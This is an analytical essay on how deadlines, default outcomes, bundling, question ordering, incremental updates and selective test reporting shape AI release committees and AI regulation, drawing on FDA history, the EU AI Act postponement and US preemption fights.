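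The deadlines don't fully explain this, because the fees that came with them also paid for more reviewers. Carpenter and Grimmer report that the FDA's staff nearly doubled between 1988 and 2002, and that separating the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra staff is almost impossible. The combination was probably important. In 2008 the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, complained about a new 180-day limit for answering petitions against generic drugs. Congress had provided no money to meet the limit, and he expected to have to take staff from other work. Yet Congress had a good reason for it, since legislators suspected that brand-name drug makers were filing many of these petitions to delay cheaper competitors.

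Even Carpenter, the deadlines' best-known critic, did not want to abolish them. He thought that other methods might balance speed and care better, and that Congress should rely more on hiring full-time staff. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, although they may have harmed some of the patients Congress meant to help.

A deadline is also less dangerous if reviewers can miss it for a good reason. Early in 2008, the official in charge of new drug reviews authorised FDA managers to miss deadlines when necessary. Reviewers need some protection from blame when they are late, or the penalty for lateness will still influence them informally. Other safeguards include a second review of rushed approvals, which a later section covers.

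The argument from the FDA's experience applies only partly to AI companies. Drug companies wanted deadlines because a separate agency controlled how long they had to wait. When OpenAI sets a launch date for its own model, the company that wants the release also limits the time for review, so it hardly needs protection from endless review. Its customers benefit from getting useful models promptly, but management can end a review whenever it chooses, even without a launch date.

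## Delay and what applies when nothing is decided

When a review runs out of time or never finishes, the fallback outcome applies. Delay therefore has the same effect as deciding for the fallback, and it suits people who prefer that outcome because nobody has to vote for it or defend it.

### Silence as approval or refusal

Suppose the chair of the release committee still wants outsiders to test a model for 2 weeks, the engineer wants 8 and the outside member wants 14. Any member may propose a number, so a vote produces 8 weeks. Testing continues while the committee deliberates.

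One possible rule allows the company to release the model after 4 weeks unless the committee has voted for more testing, while another makes the company wait until the committee votes for release. If the committee doesn't vote, the company can release the model only under the first rule.

| | Nobody can put off the vote | The chair can put it off | The outsider can put it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as approval after 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
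| Silence counts as refusal | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |

If silence counts as approval, the chair can cancel meetings until the fourth week has passed. If silence counts as refusal, the outsider can keep asking for more tests until week 14. The engineer gains nothing by stalling under either rule, because a vote already gives the engineer 8 weeks.

A member gains from stalling when they prefer the fallback to what the majority would choose, so approval by silence does not always favour the member who wants a quick release. If the limit were 10 weeks instead of 4, the chair would want a vote and the outsider would stall, since 10 weeks is closer to 14 than 8 is.

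A company can also benefit from delay without controlling the committee's calendar. If applications are approved by default when the committee misses its deadline, a company could submit a dozen models in the same week and wait for the reviewers to run out of time. The reviewers might respond by declaring applications incomplete, which would pause the deadline but lead to disputes about what a complete application contains. If applications are refused by default, the same backlog holds up every model that deserves approval.

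Both rules exist in practice. An American drug company has to wait for the FDA's approval, but OpenAI's management may go ahead if the Safety Advisory Group gives no opinion. Other procedures set a time limit without saying what happens when it passes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deals partly with AI systems that only the EU's AI Office may supervise. If national authorities ask the office to act against such a system, it should tell them within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it will not. The preamble mentions no consequence for a late answer. In the meantime the system presumably stays on the market, so silence has much the same effect as a refusal to act.

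### American agencies and their deadlines

The US Congress often orders federal agencies to write rules by a certain date. According to Sylvester (2024), agencies missed more than half of these deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over 1,400 in all. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) describes control over timing as a more basic way of controlling agencies than appointments or budgets, and one that scholars had largely overlooked. The number of missed deadlines suggests that Congress has only weak control over when agencies act.

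One reason is that agencies face few consequences for being late. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013) explains that a court can order an agency to act but cannot tell it what to decide, and that a late rule is still valid. The court can therefore do little more than set another deadline. Until the agency acts, the old law remains in force, which benefits anyone who did not want the new rule.

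Congress can stop an agency from keeping the old law by waiting. Under a "hammer provision", a rule that Congress has chosen takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, lists such provisions among the common constraints on agencies and cites research on their use in a law on food labels. However, Congress has to write the substitute rule in advance, probably with less expertise than the agency has. An agency that likes the substitute can also get it by doing nothing.

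Agencies may have political reasons for being late. Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, argues that they adjust their pace to weaken oversight by Congress, the president and the courts, hurrying to lock in a rule when the political climate is favourable and slowing down when it is less so. Legislators may also have political reasons to care about timing. *A Race for the Regs* proposes that a party controlling both Congress and the presidency will demand rules quickly, so that they are in place before an election changes who is in charge.

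Potter's argument competes with the common view that agencies are slow because of the many procedures they must follow. Several older studies, summarised in a review on the legal site Jotwell, count against that view. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong looked at 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and found almost no association between how long a rule took and review by the White House budget office. Stuart Shapiro compared American states with different procedural requirements and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking, while the procedures did not. This fits Potter's argument, but hostile legislators could also slow rulemaking by cutting an agency's budget and, with it, its staff.

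The length of a process is poor evidence of why it was slow. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, in which economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average. Rules that began with an extra notice from the agency took over four years. The notice may have slowed the work, or agencies may have used it mainly for rules that were difficult anyway.

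Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finished major rules sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2012, treats political feasibility and the agency's capacity as two separate limits on when a rule can appear. We think agencies clearly have enough freedom over timing to use it strategically. It is much less clear how many of the 1,400 missed deadlines they missed on purpose, because overwork would also make them late.

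### The postponement of Europe's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, document how they work and provide for human oversight. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists the original starting dates for these duties as 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into products such as medical devices.

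If the EU did nothing, these duties would apply on schedule. But by 2025, the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were overdue, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The European Commission, which in principle has the sole right to propose EU laws, presented an amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun after a transition period once standards were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone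 systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. This delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for the others.

Under the Commission's version, late standards would have postponed the duties automatically until the final date, so a company that wanted more time would have had a reason to hold up the standards. With fixed dates, late standards do not postpone the duties unless legislators change the law again. But the duties could once more take effect before companies know how to meet them.

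The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written during the talks, pointed out that the package could move the August date only if the institutions adopted it before then. Parliament settled its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiating with the Council the same day. The two institutions planned to finish on 28 April but reached a deal only in the early hours of 7 May, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. That left 12 weeks before the August date for all the formal steps.

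Member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament's committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

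White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, and that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. An EU regulation ordinarily takes effect on the twentieth day after publication. That would have been 13 August, after the duties would have begun, so the legislators specified the third day "as a matter of urgency".

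### How the approaching date affected the vote

The approaching date influenced the negotiators. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), the Council said that legislators had given this part of the package "utmost priority" because the duties were about to start. A legislator who wanted the postponement but disliked something else in the text could not safely hold out for a better version. Oregon's voters, similarly, might accept a budget they disliked because the fallback was worse. Opponents of the postponement, however, would have won if the talks had continued into August.

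The votes do not show how many legislators accepted the text under pressure. Abstentions made up 13 per cent of the vote in committee and 27 per cent in the full Parliament. Members who disliked both the package and the fallback had reason to abstain, but members may also have abstained for other reasons. The package also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so members who voted for it were not voting only for delay.

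Supporters of the postponement argued, with good reason, that it is hard to comply with rules before the standards are finished and the authorities that check compliance are in place. The regulation's preamble gives this as the reason for the new dates and adds that keeping the old ones risked a significant increase in costs. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, speaking for the Council presidency, said the package would provide greater legal certainty. A company that spent heavily on its own reading of the law might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

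Critics thought the EU was giving up protections before it had tried them. In October 2025, shortly before the proposal, the digital-rights network EDRi (2025) told the Commission it was alarmed at the prospect of reopening the AI Act before the law was fully in force. The Jacques Delors Centre objected that the wider digital package, which the Commission had presented as technical, made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects. People whom a high-risk system wrongly turns down for a job or a loan may have the most to lose from the delay, and they had no say in how quickly the standards were written.

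Part of the delay's effect could last well beyond 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have a grace period that, according to the preamble, also covers new copies of the same model. A hiring system that a company first sells to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting the duties as long as its design does not change significantly. By postponing the start date, the EU has probably allowed more systems to qualify for the grace period.

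The postponement may also make the next date less credible. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company €1 million and being caught unprepared costs €3 million. Ignoring costs that a postponement only defers, a company that puts the chance of another postponement above two in three can expect to save money by waiting. One postponement is a reason to think a second more likely. If many companies wait, legislators will hear in 2027 that industry is not ready.

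### What the European Ombudsman examined

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals. She made no finding in these cases about the AI package, which belongs to Omnibus VII. The case called "the Omnibus case" concerned Omnibus I, a package on companies' sustainability duties, and the other two concerned migrant smuggling and farm policy. Her criticisms are still relevant to the AI package.

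The Commission's own rules normally require it to assess the effects of a major proposal and consult the public first. They allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define the term. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) explains that the Commission relied on different grounds in the three cases it covers, including its leaders' priorities and farmers' protests. The Ombudsman concluded that, on that reading, almost anything could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders decided it was. She also objected that urgency and priority are not the same.

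The Commission also kept poor records. For Omnibus I, it could produce only an email that gave no reason for skipping the full assessment, and in the other two cases it gave the Ombudsman no written record of a decision. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the Omnibus I proposal. It published the evidence for the farm proposal seven months after the law had passed.

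The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding and that it had good reasons to act fast. One of its reasons for Omnibus I was that demanding duties were about to apply, and it wanted to postpone and simplify them first. The case for the AI package is very similar. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission needs some discretion to act quickly. She might have judged the AI package less harshly, since missing standards are a more specific reason for haste than competitiveness in general.

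The Commission then listed what it would consider when deciding whether a matter was urgent, including "legal deadlines" and the political context. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed the cases that June, called the reference to political context too vague. The Ombudsman still saw a risk of urgent procedures becoming the usual way of making EU law.

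"Legal deadlines" has a similar weakness, though it sounds more objective. The EU had known since 2024 when the high-risk duties would begin. If an institution can wait until such a date is close and then cite it as a reason to skip the usual assessment, it gains more control over the procedure by delaying. An official who learned late that the standards would not be ready would behave the same way, so the rule needs to depend on when the Commission first knew of the problem.

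### How to recognise deliberate delay

National governments in the EU were late in setting up authorities, and their ministers then voted in the Council to postpone the duties, partly for that reason. Governments that disliked the duties may therefore have had a motive to go slowly, but this is not evidence that any of them did. Many governments are short of the money and specialists needed to set up a new authority.

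Comparing countries would be more informative. If governments that wanted the postponement set up their authorities later than governments of similar size and means that did not want it, strategy would become a more plausible explanation. If the late countries were mainly small or poor, whatever their view of the AI Act, a shortage of staff would explain the delays better. For American agencies, the equivalent is to compare rules that the same agency handled in the same year. A general shortage should slow all of them, whereas an agency waiting for a friendlier Congress should mainly delay the rules that the present Congress would attack. Even this comparison is imperfect, because an agency may sincerely give more staff to the rules it thinks most important.

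Researchers could also check whether work on the standards slowed after November 2025, when a postponement became likely. A steady pace would point to a lack of capacity, while a sudden slowdown would show that the date mattered, although people with no hidden motive also tend to relax when they get more time. Internal records would help settle the matter, especially if they showed that managers had asked for more staff and been refused, or that officials had set finished work aside.

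Once a body has the money and the specialists it asked for, a lack of staff is no longer a convincing excuse for being late. The regulation calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the preamble again mentions no consequence if it fails to. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026, and they will have had well over a year's more warning.

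## Bundling decisions together and splitting them apart

Bundling means putting several questions to one yes-or-no vote. For example, the European package that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people, so a member who wanted only one of the two had to vote for both or neither. Bundling can secure a deal that separate votes would prevent, but it can also pass measures that do a group more harm than good.

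### A package that passes when its parts fail

Three members of the release committee are voting on two measures. The sales director wants to give selected customers early access to a model. The outsider wants to publish the full test results. The lawyer dislikes both, because customers without early access may complain and anyone who sues the company could use the test results. The table shows what each measure is worth to each member, in points that count the same for everyone.

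| | Sales director | Outsider | Lawyer | Total | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 of 3 |
| Publication | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 | 1 of 3 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | 2 of 3 |

Each measure fails 2 to 1 on its own, but the package passes 2 to 1 even though the lawyer loses more than the other two gain.

If every −2 were −1 instead, each measure would benefit the committee by 1 point overall but would still fail alone. The package would be worth +2 each to the sales director and the outsider and −2 to the lawyer, so it would pass with a total gain of 2. This time the committee would be worse off voting separately, because it would reject two worthwhile measures.

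The members vote the same way in both versions, so the result does not show whether a package was good. If each measure's supporter gains 3, the package passes whenever each opponent of a measure loses less than 3 from it, but it raises the members' combined total only if that loss is below 1.5.

The sales director and the outsider could try to get the same result by trading votes, but they would have to trust each other, which a package makes unnecessary. If the vote on early access came first and the outsider kept the bargain, the sales director would then gain by voting against publication.

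Other packages contain something that everybody needs. Suppose the committee has to renew its security budget, which is worth +5 to each member, and the chair adds a clause that is worth -2 to each of them. All three vote for the package, because a net gain of 3 is better than no budget, though they would remove the clause if they could amend the proposal. If the clause were worth -6 to two of them, those two would vote against the package and the budget would fail.

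### What a chair gains from adding issues

A chair can also get her way on one issue by adding another. Under the theorem about a chair who chooses each proposal after the previous vote, she has little power when the committee is deciding only how many weeks to test. If the chair wants 1 week, the lawyer 4, the engineer 6 and the outsider 10, a fallback of 6 weeks beats anything shorter.

Suppose the chair adds the number of early customers to the proposal. The fallback is 5,000, which is the number both she and the outsider want. The engineer wants 3,000 and the lawyer 2,000. The chair proposes 5 weeks and 4,000 customers. If a week again counts the same as a thousand customers, this proposal is closer than the fallback to the engineer's ideal (a distance of 1.4 instead of 2), the lawyer's (2.2 instead of 3.6) and the chair's own (4.1 instead of 5), and it passes.

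She gains because a small concession barely hurts her on an issue where she already has exactly what she wants. Giving up 100 customers would increase her distance from her ideal only from 5 to about 5.001, while even a small cut in testing would bring her noticeably closer. Ali and colleagues use this reasoning in their proof. With two issues she may still be unable to reach her favourite outcome, but adding a third almost always lets her reach it, even if the fallback on that issue already suits her.

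Side benefits, such as money, staff or anything else that the chair can take from one member and give to others, work even faster. Ali and colleagues prove that adding them to any decision lets her get her favourite outcome, as long as no single member has a veto. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, she needs at most *n* ÷ (*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. The maximum is three rounds for a committee of three that decides by majority or a committee of nine that requires six votes. It rises to nine rounds if the committee of nine requires eight votes.

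For example, the fallback might give each of the three members' teams an equal share of a research budget. In each round, the chair can take one team's share with the votes of the other two members. Members who look ahead can see that she will eventually take everything. But two of them will end up with nothing whether the first proposal passes or fails, so they have no reason to vote against it.

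In this model the chair never pays anyone for a vote. Her ability to move benefits around is enough, so an investigator looking for favours would find none. The result can also be wasteful, as in an example where the chair approves every public project, including those that cost more than they are worth, and leaves the members with all the costs. Real colleagues would probably resist, as they would in the theorem's other cases, so the more practical lesson is that a committee should be suspicious when a chair adds a budget to a question about safety.

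### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law in this way is called preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

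House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed with the moratorium included (The Markup, 2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. She warned that she would vote against the whole bill if the Senate left the moratorium in (CNN, 2025).

The Senate's version tied the moratorium to $500 million of new federal money for broadband, probably because budget bills of this kind are supposed to deal only with the budget. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting children online, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Inside Privacy reports that this deal collapsed during the Senate's all-night voting session. Blackburn and three colleagues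 from both parties then proposed removing the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

The 99-1 vote to remove the AI moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Only Thom Tillis voted no, so Cruz must have voted to remove a measure he had spent weeks defending. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, and two White House advisers backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Democrats were united against the moratorium and the Republican majority was small, so a few Republican dissenters were enough to defeat it. The remaining supporters then had little reason to vote on the losing side. The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, so losing one more vote over the moratorium would have defeated the whole bill.

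The episode fits the security budget example. The House passed the clause inside a bill that most Republicans badly wanted. The clause failed in the Senate, where members could vote on it separately. By then it had also become a danger to the bill, because some members whose votes the bill needed had too much to lose by supporting it.

Its supporters soon tried again. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were promoting similar language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led a late push, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

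On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the proposal. He said it needed "a separate coalition", according to PYMNTS. In other words, adding it would have lost the defence bill votes. More than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress against the proposal, and ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, accused the industry of trying to "sneak" it through. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that even after the attempt failed, nobody outside the negotiations knew what the text would have been. This is a good argument against late additions to large bills, whatever they contain, because people cannot object to wording they have not seen.

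These two failures do not show that bundling is a weak tool. Journalists covered the attempts because they were controversial, and a clause that nobody notices can pass without coverage.

### The 2026 bills

Nine days after Scalise's remarks, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, a condition much like the one the Senate had removed in July. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules could override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

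On 4 June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different package in a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In return, it offered federal safety rules for the largest models. It would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

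The 2025 moratorium would have taken authority from the states and relied on an unrelated bill to pass. The 2026 draft was closer to the sales director's bargain with the outsider, since companies would get a single set of rules and people worried about AI would get audits and incident reports. Whether it was a good bargain depends on the size of the losses. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike the lawyer in the example, the state legislators who stood to lose authority had no vote. In June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

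The main argument for a national rule is that state laws impose conflicting duties. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, points to state laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He says that small firms bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from taxes on faster growth. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, and because it covers only the budget, it leaves out what residents would lose if their state could not protect them.

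Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the same panel. Alan Butler of EPIC accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Schruers himself said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. The two sides are therefore closer than the 2025 votes suggest.

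The drafters then split the draft into separate bills. As one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of its content cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Splitting the draft let each committee work on the subject it knew, but it also weakened the bargain, because Congress could now pass research funding without the safety rules. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

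On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the bargain. The FRONTIER Act had barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Her version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to this and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

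The November elections help to explain the timing. From January the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which gives supporters of broad preemption reason to accept a modest deal in December and opponents reason to wait. By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no law preempting state AI rules. It had about three weeks left to sit, and federal funding was due to expire on 12 December, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). Because a funding bill also has to pass, anyone who wanted to attach a clause again had a good opportunity.

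People who want stricter rules use the same method. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption from competition law for AI to a defence bill. In November, members of both parties tried to add limits on exports of advanced chips to China to the next defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both supported the limits. Much of the proposed wording came from bills that had already been introduced, so critics had more to examine than they did in December 2025. Yet a member who thinks the chip limits are unwise may have to accept them or vote against funding for the armed forces.

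### Voting on the reasons or on the result

Splitting a question can change the answer as much as joining two together. Suppose three reviewers agree that a company should release a model only if its capability is below a danger threshold and its safeguards are adequate.

| | Capability below the line? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
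| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel approves the release if it votes on the two reasons and lets those votes decide the outcome, but refuses it if it votes only on the release itself. The majority's answers contradict one another even though each reviewer's answers are consistent.

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no counting rule can remove this problem while meeting three conditions. The rule must work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, count every member equally, and decide each claim only from the members' opinions on that claim, in the same way for every claim. When a group judges two separate claims and whether both are true, no such rule always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

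A group therefore has to give something up to avoid the contradiction. It can vote only on the reasons, vote only on the result, or require more than two-thirds of the votes for any finding. The higher threshold prevents the contradiction because if more than two-thirds of the panel accepted each of three statements, at least one person would have to accept all three, and no consistent person accepts that capability is low, that safeguards are adequate and that the company should still not release. But a panel of nine would need seven votes for every finding and might often reach none, in which case the fallback would apply.

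List later studied groups that take such questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as binding. In work published in 2004, he showed that the order can determine the outcome. The three reviewers could reach any of these results:

| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | What then follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, safeguards, release | Below the line | Adequate | Release |
| Release, capability, safeguards | No release | Below the line | Safeguards are inadequate |
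| Release, safeguards, capability | No release | Adequate | Capability is above the line |

The last two orders both stop the release, but they commit the panel to different explanations, each of which two of the three reviewers reject. The explanation matters because the company's engineers would strengthen the safeguards in one case and change the model in the other. With an odd number of reviewers who answer every question, the order changes the answers only when the majorities on the separate questions contradict one another.

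A reviewer who understands the procedure may also vote dishonestly. The second reviewer opposes release but thinks the model's capability is below the line. If the panel votes on the reasons, an honest vote on capability helps approve the release. This reviewer can block the release by voting that capability is above the line, and the panel's record will then contain a finding that most members do not believe.

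The better method depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time on each question, independently of the others.

| The model in fact has | Released after votes on the reasons | Released after a vote on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability and adequate safeguards | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

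Voting on the result is more cautious than voting on each condition separately. It releases fewer unsafe models, but also fewer safe ones, because release requires both conditions to hold and any majority that accepts both must accept each.

Many safety frameworks work the other way round. OpenAI's requires special safeguards only when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so either low capability or adequate safeguards would be enough to permit release. Suppose one reviewer thinks only the capability is acceptable, another thinks only the safeguards are, and a third accepts neither. Two of the three favour release, but each reason fails by 2 to 1, so voting on the reasons is more cautious here than voting on release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on capability and safeguards, so it could face this choice if its members voted. A chair who knew their opinions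 could then influence the result by choosing whether to ask for findings on each report or for a single recommendation.

### Small upgrades that add up

A release procedure can also split one large decision over time. Suppose the company must send an update to the release committee only if it scores more than 5 points higher than the previous version on a test of dangerous capabilities. The committee would refuse any model that scored above 50. The last model it reviewed scored 30, and the company then produces six updates, each scoring 4 points higher than the version before. The sixth scores 54, but the company doesn't have to send any of them to the committee.

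| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last version reviewed, if that is the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 8, so the committee reviews it |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 46 | 4 | 8, so the committee reviews it |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 54 | 4 | 8, so the committee reviews it |

If the company compares each update only with the previous one, the sixth exceeds the limit and nobody reviews it. The committee would have refused a single jump from 30 to 54, but nobody asks it to approve one. If the company instead compares each update with the last version reviewed, the committee reviews the sixth in time. Under this rule, an update can still score up to 5 points more than the last version reviewed without another review. To be sure of keeping models at or below 50, the committee would have to start objecting at 45.

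Errors in testing make the problem worse. If scores vary by several points from one run to the next, testers may report after every update that there was no clear change from the previous version. All six reports could be accurate even though the final model is far more capable than the one the committee approved. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software companies release frequent small updates for ordinary commercial reasons.

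Some safety frameworks have based reassessment on cumulative change. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a new comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) reached four times that of the last model to receive one. If each update tripled effective compute, the second would trigger an assessment at nine times the original amount. If each model had been compared only with the previous version, three such updates could have reached 27 times the original amount without an assessment. The policy also required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set similar intervals of a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress.

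OpenAI relied more on judgement in the April 2025 version of its framework, which covered small updates if they brought "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. That wording leaves open whether the company should measure the increase from the previous version or from the last one it fully reviewed. Six modest gains, each about as large as the developers expected, might never qualify. California's 2025 law on frontier models takes a cumulative approach to a different question, whether a model is large enough for the law to apply. It counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training.

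A fixed interval leaves less room for judgement than OpenAI's test because it is a numerical rule, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model can become much more capable without further training when a company connects it to better tools. Reviewing models at fixed time intervals catches some of these changes, but it also means reviewing some models that have hardly changed.

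## When evidence is gathered and disclosed

Even when a company is required to test its models at set intervals, someone still decides when each round of testing ends. A person who wants a particular result can keep testing until it appears, then stop.

### Five attempts and one report

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous model passes the safety test 10 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time. The release committee asks for a passing result, and the developer may run the test five times and report only the best attempt. A dangerous model fails all five attempts 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so it passes at least once 41 per cent of the time.

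| Attempts allowed | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least once | Chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 88% | 8.9% |

With 20 attempts, a reported pass should barely lower the committee's estimate of the risk from the 10 per cent it would have assumed without any test. A committee that knew the number of attempts could allow for this, but one that believed there had been a single test would put the risk at 1.2 per cent in every row.

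The unreported tests can matter far more than the reported one. If the developer ran five tests and the model passed only the last, someone who saw all five results would put the chance of danger at about 99 per cent.

This can happen without anyone falsifying results. Developers often have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a software crash or a wrong setting. But if they look for such errors only after a failure, they will rerun the failures and keep the passes. Repairing the model between attempts is different, because the later pass is evidence about a changed model. The 41 per cent figure also holds only if each attempt is independent. If the noise comes mostly from badly chosen questions that stay the same every time, extra attempts do less to help a dangerous model pass.

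### An applicant who decides when to stop

Reporting every result would not remove the advantage of choosing when to stop the research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies an applicant who pays for research and a regulator who decides whether to approve the product. The applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives.

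Suppose half of all models are safe, and the regulator counts approving a safe one as a gain of 1 and an unsafe one as a loss of 2. If *q* is the probability that a model is safe, approving it is worth *q* − 2(1 − *q*) to her, so she approves when *q* is at least two-thirds.

If testing is free and instant, and the developer can request approval only once but whenever it likes, it tests until *q* reaches two-thirds and then applies. Out of 100 models, all 50 safe ones eventually reach that threshold, but so do 25 of the unsafe ones, whose early results happen to look good. The regulator gains 50 from the safe models and loses 50 from the unsafe ones. She is no better off than if she had refused everything, although the developer hid nothing and she made the best decision each time.

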